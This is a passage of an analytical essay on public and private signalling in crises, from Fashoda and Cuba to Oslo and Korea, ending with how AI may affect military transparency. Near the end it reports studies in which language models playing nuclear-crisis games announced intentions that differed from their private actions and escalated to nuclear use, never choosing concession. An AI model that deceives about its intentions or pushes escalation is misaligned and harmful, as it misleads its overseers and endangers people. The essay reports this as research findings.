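Both Schultz and his critics have used the Fashoda crisis of 1898, so it is a direct test of their claims. In July a French captain, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, reached Fashoda on the upper Nile with little more than a hundred men and claimed it for France. In September General Kitchener arrived with a much larger British and Egyptian force. Nobody fired, but the British government insisted that Marchand leave. In October the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising correspondence with France, and his Liberal predecessor, Lord Rosebery, publicly supported him. France agreed to withdraw in early November.

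Schultz treats the Fashoda crisis as an example of clear signalling. He argues that publishing the letters made it hard for Salisbury to retreat, and that the Liberals' support showed that another British government would have taken the same position. France, bitterly divided by the Dreyfus affair, could not show similar unity. Finel and Lord emphasise that newspapers in both countries reported unauthorised opinions, gave prominence to belligerent statements and played down conciliatory ones. In their view, peace survived because a few ministers ignored this coverage and kept talking in secret, and because France accepted a humiliating defeat.

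If noise had confused the French government, we would expect it to have misjudged whether Britain would fight, and there is little sign that it did. The foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, wrote to his wife that France was quite incapable of fighting a naval war against Britain, even with Russian help. He had good reason to avoid one even without Rosebery's speech. The speech may have shown him that waiting would not bring better terms, but Britain's naval strength is enough to explain his retreat.

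Snyder and Borghard argue that the order of events also weakens the audience-cost reading. The British public was angry as soon as it heard about Marchand, and hardliners in the cabinet were pressing Salisbury, who was inclined to be more flexible. He published the letters after that, so the commitment was more a result of the anger than a cause of it.

The publicity did do harm, mainly by making it hard for Salisbury to offer France anything in return for leaving Fashoda. Lord writes that seeing each other's belligerent rhetoric "only fanned the flames". In her later book, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Limits of Transparency*, she warns more generally that openness can "highlight hostility". Finel and Lord go too far in suggesting that there might have been no crisis without the publicity, because the two expeditions would have met at Fashoda whatever the newspapers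 printed.

An earlier British warning fits Schultz's argument better than the crisis does. In March 1895 Sir Edward Grey, then a junior minister, told Parliament that Britain would regard a French expedition to the upper Nile as an "unfriendly act". Some of his senior colleagues thought he had gone too far, and France sent Marchand the following year.

### Signals that officials garble

Noise can also come from inside a government. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) argue that the diplomats, soldiers and other officials who deliver a leader's signals may send something different from what the leader meant. They expect this to happen more when the leader and the officials share little information and nobody checks what goes out. Using sources from six countries, they compare India's signals to China in 1962, before India reformed its institutions, with its signals to Pakistan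 in 1965.

Casler and Jost call institutions "open" when information moves freely within the government. India in 1962 had elections, an opposition and a lively press, but its institutions could still be closed in this sense. A democracy may therefore reveal a great deal about its politics and still send confusing official messages.

Mao Zedong also misread India's public debate, according to research that Snyder and Borghard cite. He did not understand how plural Indian politics was, and in 1959 he took criticism of China in the Indian press as evidence that Nehru's government supported the rebels in Tibet. Nehru published his correspondence with China that September and reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up the disputed territory. This resembles Fearon's mechanism, but Snyder and Borghard think Nehru wanted a hard line anyway and that Indians were angry with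 China itself. They also suggest, more simply, that his stand may have failed to deter China because the Chinese expected India to fight and were confident of winning. If so, clearer signals of resolve would not have helped, because India was the side that had misjudged the military balance.

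## Do secret or open negotiations settle disputes better?

Rivals might settle disputes better in private if they often misread public statements. But after 1914 many people blamed secret diplomacy for the First World War. The British campaigner E. D. Morel argued that ministers had made commitments without telling the people who would have to fight to honour them. In November 1917, Russia's new Bolshevik government gave the critics more evidence by publishing secret treaties from the foreign ministry's files, including a 1915 treaty that promised Italy Austrian territory if it joined the Allies.

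Those treaties can't have caused the war, because governments signed them after it began. The main pre-war alliances were only partly secret, since everyone knew that France was allied with Russia and Germany with Austria. The critics had a better case against Britain's military talks with France, which Grey hid from most of the cabinet until 1911. But Britain made no binding promise in those talks, so even if they had been published, Germany could not have been certain what Britain would do. Bas and Schub found that secret alliances make miscalculation more likely. Such alliances also tend to be shallow, according to *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders*, because steps such as basing troops on an ally's territory would reveal them.

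### What Wilson meant by openness

In January 1918 President Wilson made "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" the first of his Fourteen Points. Engelsberg Ideas links this to a liberal belief that when governments keep fewer secrets, they have less reason to fear that others are cheating or planning an attack.

Wilson's phrase covers both the agreement and the talks that produce it, but he soon stopped insisting on open talks. In March 1918 he told his secretary of state that he had not meant to rule out private discussion of delicate matters, only secret agreements. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, he settled the main terms in private with the leaders of Britain, France and Italy. Reporters could attend the full sessions, which mostly approved what the four men had already decided. The treaty was public, and the League of Nations required its members to register and publish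 their treaties, a rule the United Nations kept a version of.

Wilson tried an open approach once in Paris, and it went badly. In April 1919, when the private talks were stuck on Italy's claim to the Adriatic port of Fiume, he published a statement appealing directly to the Italian people instead of their government. The prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, left for Rome, where cheering crowds made it even harder for him to give way.

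Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, uses a mathematical model to compare public and private bargaining. In the model, an audience encourages negotiators to posture. Suppose voters think there is an 80 per cent chance that their negotiator is loyal to them. A disloyal negotiator would always make a certain concession, while a loyal one would make it only when the facts justified it, which is half the time. Voters' confidence in her falls to 67 per cent if they see her concede and rises to 100 per cent if they see her refuse, so she has a motive to refuse even when conceding would be best for them. If every negotiator responds by refusing, voters learn nothing from a refusal, but the first to concede would still look disloyal.

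When negotiations are secret, voters see only the final deal, which also depends on the other side. If loyal negotiators return with a given deal 75 per cent of the time and disloyal ones 90 per cent, seeing that deal lowers voters' confidence in their negotiator's loyalty only from 80 to 77 per cent. But secrecy also makes voters less likely to catch a negotiator who has betrayed them.

Stasavage finds support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over whether parliaments should debate in public, and in a more recent dispute over the European Union's Council of Ministers. None of these disputes involved a threat of war, so this is evidence about posturing in general more than about crises between enemies.

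### The missiles in Turkey

On 27 October 1962, eleven days after Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. The fifteen American missiles there, called Jupiters, were already out of date. Kennedy told his advisers that most people would think the trade fair. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months, but that the promise would lapse if the Soviets mentioned it in public. The next day Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, and said nothing about Turkey. The last Jupiters left in April 1963.

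Kennedy had several reasons to hide the promise. Turkey wanted to keep the missiles, and an open trade would have suggested to NATO governments that the United States would bargain away an ally's defences to protect itself. Congressional elections were also ten days away. Khrushchev stood to gain from publicity, which would have shown that he got something for his retreat. He kept quiet anyway, and China accused him of surrendering. When Khrushchev sent a letter recording the deal, Robert Kennedy handed it back, saying, according to Dobrynin, that it might surface one day and damage his career.

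Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey may not have decided the Cuban missile crisis. Using Soviet records, the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Khrushchev had already told his colleagues they should settle for an American pledge not to invade Cuba when Dobrynin's report of the promise arrived. Secrecy may not have been essential either. In 1987 Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, revealed that Kennedy had prepared a way for the UN secretary-general to propose the trade publicly if the private offer failed. Some historians doubt the story. If it is true, Kennedy was at least considering an open deal, even though it would have done him more political harm.

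Concealing the trade misled people about why Khrushchev had backed down. In 1963 McNamara assured a congressional committee that there had been no deal over the Jupiter missiles, and most Americans concluded that Kennedy's firmness alone had been enough. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, admitted in a 1988 book that the secrecy had misled their colleagues, allies and successors.

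One of the people they misled was the vice president, Lyndon Johnson, who later escalated the war in Vietnam. But McNamara, Bundy and Rusk knew about the trade and still supported escalation as Johnson's advisers, so the false lesson can't explain their advice. It may have made compromise harder to defend to a public that thought Kennedy had never needed one.

### Threats that the other side can give in to quietly

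Robert Kennedy also warned Dobrynin that evening that the United States would remove the missiles itself if the Soviets did not. Audience-cost theory implies that a private warning carries less weight than a public one, because a leader faces no penalty at home for dropping it. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, adds that the threatened leader also has an audience at home.

Suppose a leader would lose 10 by giving in to a threat and 20 by fighting. If the threat is public, his voters will punish him by another 15 for giving in, so he would rather fight even if he is certain the threat is genuine. If the threat is private, he may think it only 60 per cent likely to be genuine, but he would still lose 12 on average by resisting, so he gives in. The less believable threat works better here because it is easier to obey. In Kurizaki's own model, a private threat of limited credibility can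 be as compelling as a fully credible public one.

A private threat also needs some credibility to work. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites Anne Sartori's theory that this credibility comes from reputation. A state that will have to bargain again has reason not to let a rival catch it bluffing, even in private.

Kurizaki's example is the Alaska-Canada border dispute. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let a panel of three Americans, two Canadians and one British judge decide it. He privately made sure British ministers knew he would impose the American line if the panel deadlocked. The British judge sided with the Americans on most points, and Britain could present its retreat as a legal verdict. But Britain also wanted American friendship, and Canada's claim was weak in places, so the threat may not have been decisive.

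The two Canadians refused to sign, and Canadian newspapers accused Britain of sacrificing their country. Turkey had no say in the 1962 trade either. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that private talks let states strike deals at others' expense. Some secret agreements may therefore be easier to reach only because the people who will bear the losses are absent from the talks.

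### Jerusalem and Oslo

In September 1977 Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, travelled in disguise to Morocco to meet Hassan Tuhami, an envoy of President Sadat. The Mossad had helped open the channel. Engelsberg Ideas suggests that intelligence services suit this work because they already know each other from spying on each other. Tuhami asked for the return of all the land Israel had occupied in 1967. Dayan later denied promising anything, while Tuhami remembered clear assurances about the Sinai.

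Two months later Sadat flew to Jerusalem and addressed the Israeli parliament. The meeting in Morocco probably made him more confident that Israel would negotiate seriously, but it could not convince ordinary Israelis, who knew nothing about it. Days before the visit, Israel's army chief warned publicly that it might be cover for another attack like the one in 1973. The visit was convincing partly because it did Sadat so much political harm. His foreign minister resigned in protest, and several Arab governments broke off relations with him. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, one publicly known success of this kind can make later leaders trusting enough to keep the peace.

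The detailed bargaining was private again. In September 1978 Sadat and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, spent thirteen days with President Carter at Camp David, where Carter kept reporters away. The resulting agreements were public, and the Israeli parliament approved them by 84 votes to 19.

The Oslo talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) stayed secret for longer. Although the PLO was not a state, the talks show what secrecy can do for enemies who officially refuse to meet. Two Israeli academics began talking to a senior PLO official in Norway in January 1993, and Israel could have disowned them if the talks had failed. Israeli diplomats joined in May. Meanwhile, official Israeli and Palestinian delegations were meeting in Washington, in front of the press, and making no progress. Most of the delegates did not know about the talks in Norway. The negotiators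 initialled an agreement in August, and the public learned of it only then.

Secrecy was probably only one reason the Oslo talks succeeded where the Washington talks failed. Israel had kept the PLO out of the official talks in Washington, but the Palestinian delegates there took their instructions from the PLO, whose leaders had little reason to let others make a deal. In Norway, Israel negotiated with the PLO itself, which had the power to decide. Even so, Israel probably could not have started those talks openly, because its own law had banned contact with the PLO until January 1993.

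The Israeli parliament approved the Oslo agreement by only 61 votes to 50. Haidar Abdel-Shafi, who led the Palestinian delegation in Washington, criticised it strongly. This fits a warning in an event report from Tufts University that, although early secrecy builds trust between negotiators, people at home may feel blindsided if it lasts too long. Israelis had ten months between Sadat's visit and Camp David to get used to the idea of peace with Egypt, but far less time to get used to Oslo.

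Still, the two agreements differed in ways that mattered more than timing. Egypt offered a full peace in return for a desert where few Israelis lived. The Oslo agreement left Jerusalem, the refugees, the settlements and the borders for later. Early polls found majorities on both sides in favour of Oslo, which suggests the surprise did limited damage. Support fell as attacks on Israelis continued and the settlements grew.

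### What the White House believed about Berlin

In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev started a private correspondence with Kennedy. Kennedy replied that the letters must stay wholly private so that he and Khrushchev could write without the usual cold-war polemics. Researchers can't easily test whether such private messages influence a rival, because they need a record of both the messages and how the other side interpreted them.

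Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, assembled such a record for the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 from more than 18,000 declassified documents. According to their April 2018 draft, these were 3,977 State Department telegrams, mostly reporting private conversations; 10,715 public statements recorded by an American monitoring service; and 3,726 White House documents. They divided the documents into passages of up to 300 words, read about 1,900 of these, and judged whether each expressed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin or, in the White House papers, American concern about it. They then trained a computer model to classify the rest. They also added 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports, mostly cases in which Western military convoys could not pass.

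Katagiri and Min then looked at weekly changes in American concern. Hostile acts had the largest effect, followed by private statements and then public ones. In the draft, a private threat from a senior Soviet official eventually raised the number of worried White House documents by 5 to 8 per cent, and a hostile act raised it by 12 to 15 per cent. The effect of a senior official's public threat was too small to distinguish from zero. The published estimates differ somewhat, but the ranking is the same. Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were, as Katagiri and Min expected, because a government speaking in public addresses its own people and allies as well as its rival.

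This is strong evidence against the view that private statements are worthless, but part of the result may come from how information reached the White House. American diplomats chose which conversations to report, and their telegrams went to officials whose job was to read them, while nobody filtered the public broadcasts in the same way. The study also measures whether a message worried the Americans, not whether it was true. In August 1961 Khrushchev said privately that the Soviet Union would certainly go to war if the West tried to force its way into Berlin after he signed a treaty with East Germany. He never signed the treaty, so a government that took the warning as a forecast would have overestimated the danger.

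*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 Americans, found the opposite ranking. Both kinds of threat made a country seem more likely to stand firm, but public threats did so slightly more. The two results are compatible if the problem with public threats is that they get lost among other statements. Survey participants read one clear threat, while the White House had to pick it out from thousands of broadcasts.

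Katagiri and Min also use the 1973 Middle East war to show how governments misread public signals. Late on 24 October the United States put its forces on alert around the world to warn the Soviet Union against intervening. The alert baffled Soviet leaders, many of whom decided that President Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. But the United States had also misread a private signal. It ordered the alert in response to a threat in a private letter to Nixon from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who had no intention of fighting.

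### Keeping a rival's secret

Governments sometimes hide from the public what their rivals already know, even when fighting those rivals. From November 1950, Soviet pilots in Chinese uniforms fought American aircraft over Korea. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the Americans soon heard them speaking Russian over the radio. By early 1952, American intelligence agencies had concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way with the Soviet Union, according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019). Neither government told its people. Paul Nitze, then a senior State Department official, later explained that the American public "would demand retaliation" (quoted in Korean War Educator).

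Carson (2015), in *Facing Off and Saving Face*, calls the American and Soviet silence about Soviet pilots in Korea "tacit collusion". Each side wanted to win in Korea, but neither wanted a world war. If Truman had announced that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, he would have found it much harder to keep the war limited. Sending the pilots secretly also showed Washington that Stalin cared enough to intervene but was not looking for an open fight.

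H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), which discusses Carson's later book, puts the secret Soviet force at 40,000 to 70,000 people over the course of the Korean War. The book examines sixteen interventions in four wars, and its explanation fits twelve of them. One reviewer, Dan Reiter, points out that the choice of secrecy also depends on how much force an intervention needs. China could not have driven the Americans out of North Korea with a few disguised pilots, so it sent an army too large to hide and accepted the risk. Another reviewer, John Schuessler, thinks the theory requires leaders to fear a wider war enough that they all want to avoid it, yet also to believe it could easily happen. He suspects that governments keep interventions secret mostly in wars they are willing to lose.

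Secrets of this kind last only while both governments prefer silence. The Soviet Union said little about most of the U-2 flights until it shot one down in 1960, because complaining earlier would have revealed that it could not stop them. Kennedy's promise to withdraw the missiles from Turkey was more secure because he had made it conditional on silence. Khrushchev would have gained some prestige by revealing the promise, but Kennedy might then have kept the missiles in place.

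The two governments also have to control the evidence, as they largely did in Korea. Winter-Levy notes that commercial satellites, smartphones and groups such as Bellingcat increasingly expose covert operations. Carson answers that a government can still refuse to admit what everyone knows, and that its refusal signals some restraint. Russia denied for years that its soldiers were fighting in eastern Ukraine, long after journalists had identified some of them by name. The denials may have helped keep that war limited until 2022.

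## What does the record imply for transparency produced by AI?

Intelligence agencies collect more pictures and messages than their staff can examine. AI lets them examine far more, and it lets small countries and private researchers do work that once needed a large agency. It also makes some secrets harder to keep and some evidence easier to fake.

### Watching armies

In November 2026 Poland's military hired the Polish company SATIM to supply software that automatically analyses radar satellite images (Adamowski 2026, *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*). Radar works at night and through cloud, such as the cloud that hid Cuba from a Corona satellite in 1962. Chinese researchers say their own system cuts analysis time and overcomes obstacles without human help (Kong 2026, *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*). One satellite has identified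 what it was photographing while still in orbit (Nield 2026, *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*).

People outside government can now do some of what spy agencies struggled to do in 1960. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026*, used commercial images and other public sources to show that Russia is replacing its missiles and bombers much more slowly than planned. Findings like this could help prevent another missile gap now that American and Russian inspections have ended. Wilson (2021), in *More to See and More to Hide*, expected satellites to become more valuable if the New START treaty lapsed, though he did not think they could fully replace it.

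Hiding preparations will also get harder. Before its 1998 nuclear tests, India kept its workers out of sight when American satellites passed over, which happened once every three days according to news reports. By 2018 a single company could photograph the whole Earth daily, and software can now search those pictures for changes.

The historical evidence is most encouraging for visible troop movements, since pairs of states with reconnaissance satellites had fewer deadly disputes. But part of the explanation was that everyone knows the satellites are there. An army can't see how good its rival's AI software is, so it may still expect to surprise it. A government that wants its software to deter an attack may have to reveal what it can detect, which would help the rival evade it.

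Automated searches can also produce many false alarms. If software checks 10,000 sites a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will raise ten false alarms every day. Optimists can reply that software may learn what normal activity looks like at each site, and that fewer false alarms would make its warnings much more credible. A government can also publish findings based on commercial images without exposing a spy. American officials did not have that option in February 2022, when reporters asked for evidence of Russia's planned fake video.

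### Finding missiles and submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on hiding some weapons so that a country can retaliate after a surprise attack. Better tracking of these weapons could therefore make both sides less safe.

China has particular reason to worry that its nuclear missiles could be found. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, China's missile submarines are far noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. China therefore relies heavily on mobile land-based missiles. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could watch most of their likely hiding places almost continuously.

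A disarming attack would still be extremely hard. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that the attacker would have to destroy the submarines and mobile launchers at the same time, and stop the victim from firing as soon as it detected the attack.

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others. The table shows how much the outcome of an attack depends on the last few percentage points of that chance.

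| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

On these figures, tracking might improve for years with little effect on deterrence, and then a small further improvement might have a large effect. In practice, the attacker's successes and failures would probably be linked, because one decoy that fooled the software could save many launchers at once. For the same chance per launcher, this makes destroying every launcher more likely than the table shows. In the extreme case, where the attacker destroys either all 100 launchers or none, a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one means a 90 per cent chance that none survives and a 10 per cent chance that all do.

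The closest precedent dates from September 1961, when Carl Kaysen outlined a surprise attack on the small Soviet nuclear force and Kennedy did not pursue it. Soviet missiles then stood at fixed sites, so a photograph stayed useful for months, whereas a photograph of a mobile launcher may be out of date within an hour.

The more likely danger is what the weaker side does to protect itself, as Khrushchev may have done by sending missiles to Cuba after the United States exposed Soviet weakness. The weaker country might build more weapons, as FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) predicts. It might also plan to launch on warning, or let local commanders fire without further orders. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that countries are less likely to take such risks with AI when they are confident that they could retaliate. Wilson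 thought in 2021 that Russia and the United States had less to fear because their arsenals were so large, and that satellites were unlikely to expose hidden weapons soon. But he wrote before the AI systems described above existed.

### Reading secret messages

On 2 December 2026 three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies said this was not an "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption.

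The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, and he expected the threat to remain a national security matter, beyond the reach of criminals (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). OpenAI and Anthropic then said that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses and that they would not publish the methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

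These statements don't show that governments can now read each other's diplomatic messages. But *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports that the NSA also said adversaries are storing encrypted information to decrypt later. Negotiators may therefore have to assume that a rival will eventually read what they write today. Robert Kennedy refused to keep Khrushchev's letter about the missiles in Turkey because it might surface one day. Negotiators who share his fear may write less down or make fewer concessions.

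Past codebreaking gives little reason to expect that future codebreaking will prevent wars. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before Pearl Harbor, but the secrecy meant to protect this source kept the messages from the commanders in Hawaii.

The codebreakers of 1917 and 1941 hid their success so that the other side would keep using the same codes, but this time the agencies have announced that a weakness exists and urged people to replace the affected systems. Doing so should make new messages safer, though stored ones will remain exposed. Other governments don't know exactly what Washington and London know, and may suspect them of reading more than they can.

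### Forged evidence

Satellite images persuade people partly because they have been hard to fake. Wilson quotes Melissa Hanham and Jeffrey Lewis, who warn that proof in one image may not matter "if another image can be offered".

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has deployed missiles at a certain site. A photograph of missiles there would reach the press 80 per cent of the time if they were present and only 1 per cent of the time if they were not, so seeing one should raise the analyst's estimate to 90 per cent. If forgeries increase that 1 per cent to 40 per cent, seeing a photograph should raise the estimate only to 18 per cent. Good forgeries therefore weaken real evidence too, and a guilty government can dismiss a true photograph as a fake.

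Russia's fake videos in 2022 failed partly because their makers carelessly left recording dates in the files. Future forgers may make fewer such mistakes. But a government with its own satellites knows where its pictures came from, much as members of the Open Skies Treaty trusted photographs because their own people had been on the aircraft. Forgery will probably mislead voters, journalists and small states more than it misleads the major powers. It could still matter in a crisis, because an angry public can make it harder for leaders to compromise.

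### Predicting what a rival will do

Governments would benefit most from AI that could predict a rival's decisions, but the historical record is least encouraging about such predictions. Stalin received warnings but did not believe them. In 1973 Sadat could still have changed his mind on the day of the attack, so even a perfect analyst could not have been certain it would happen.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) tested how AI models judge each other in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced.

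The models were generally good at describing each other and predicting moves, but they could fail badly when a game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 had often threatened more than it carried out. Gemini noted that this "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted a milder move and lost the game to a nuclear attack. Eli Zeira made a similar mistake in 1973, after he had correctly played down two earlier alarms. In both cases, the opponent's past restraint was a poor guide because its situation had changed.

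The models were also very aggressive. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. One model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, and random accidents built into the game caused two other all-out nuclear wars. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender.

Earlier experiments had similar results. Rivera and colleagues (2024) let AI agents run eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). The agents chose from 27 possible actions over 14 simulated days, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which also cites a study in which one model escalated far more than another. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts facing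 the same US-China crisis, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

These results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions, but they are weaker evidence against using models as advisers. Payne's models played a game that one side would win, with no citizens to protect. No people played the same game for comparison. A human leader could also reject a model's advice.

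Whether leaders would reject bad advice is a separate question. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated about AI and less likely to rely on it too much. The paper suggests that training helps, but warns that standing orders to trust an algorithm more than it deserves could do harm even if the officers had good judgement.

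Agreement between AI systems could be misleading too, like agreement between two sources that rely on the same rumour. If two agencies use similar models trained on similar material, the models may make the same mistake, and ministers may take the agreement as confirmation.

### Less time to decide

Faster analysis could give leaders more time. In October 1962 Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba two days after the U-2 photographed them. Software might have found them within minutes, giving him two more days to consider his response.

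Leaders lose time when the other side also acts faster, or when they fear that it will. Horowitz describes how the speed of AI-assisted conventional war could make a government fear losing before it could make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. DefenceTalk's *Future of War Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a RAND wargame.

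Automating early warning of a nuclear attack is especially risky. Horowitz notes that designers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, since there are hardly any real ones. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly dismissed a satellite warning that an officer with more trust in the machine might have believed.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* offers the best answer to this worry, arguing that software trained on real crises would learn that war is rare, and so would seldom mistake an ordinary reconnaissance flight for the start of one. This is plausible, but the same expectation could lead the software to miss a real attack. Horowitz adds that armed forces want systems that work, and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He thinks the danger is greatest while people expect too much of a new system, and may fall as they learn its limits.

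### Openness about AI programmes

The same CSIS study tested whether knowing about a rival's AI makes people more careful. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years' experience in national security played through a simulated crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers in early 2023. The organisers randomly assigned them to groups, only some of which were told how far the rival had adopted AI. Everything else was the same, including the rival's scripted moves.

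In the first round, players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest responses 10 times, compared with 4 for players who did not. They chose middling responses 14 times, compared with 23. The overall difference in severity was not statistically significant. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes in the third round, the uninformed players responded significantly more harshly. Both groups saw about the same risk of nuclear escalation.

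This is weak evidence that openness about military AI could help. Players discussed their choices in groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. The harsher strikes were the only significant difference among the study's many comparisons. The study also tested knowledge of AI that a rival already used, which may have very different effects from news that the rival is improving quickly.

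On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement under which countries would disclose AI risks and incidents, among other commitments (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The nearest precedent is probably the advance notice that European governments gave of military exercises, which was most useful when neither side wanted a war. Horowitz suggests a narrower agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea.

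A government that admits to an AI failure is more believable than one that boasts of a success, because the admission is embarrassing. But the admission may also show a rival what to exploit. If the Soviet Union had told the United States about Petrov's false alarm at the time, American leaders might have become more cautious, but they would also have learned that Soviet early warning was unreliable. The problem Coe and Vaynman identify with inspections also applies here, because an inspector who can check how a model behaves may also learn how to copy or sabotage it.

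Disclosing progress raises a different problem. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI reported how well its models predict unseen text after their initial training, using the company's own code as the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculated from these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

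A rival government could conclude from this that it will soon fall behind. In the earlier example of preventive war, B attacked because it expected A's chance of winning to rise from 0.4 to 0.9. With the same costs, B would have waited if it had expected a rise to only 0.7. News of rapid progress might raise a rival's forecast from 0.7 to 0.9, or lower it from 0.9 to 0.7 if the rival had feared even faster progress. The effect therefore depends on the rival's earlier beliefs and on how it thinks better text prediction translates into military power, which the record does not show.

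A government that fears falling behind in AI may not be likely to attack. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan 2025) treats as hype the idea that a rival's pursuit of superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Such a government could more easily spend more on its own AI, steal its rival's methods or ask for an agreement. The American missile build-up of the 1960s suggests that a race may not slow even when one side learns it is ahead.

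As of early December 2026, it was too soon to tell whether such disclosures reassure rivals or spur them on. Useful evidence would include records of how officials in Beijing or Moscow interpreted OpenAI's figures, and whether they changed their spending or their interest in talks afterwards.
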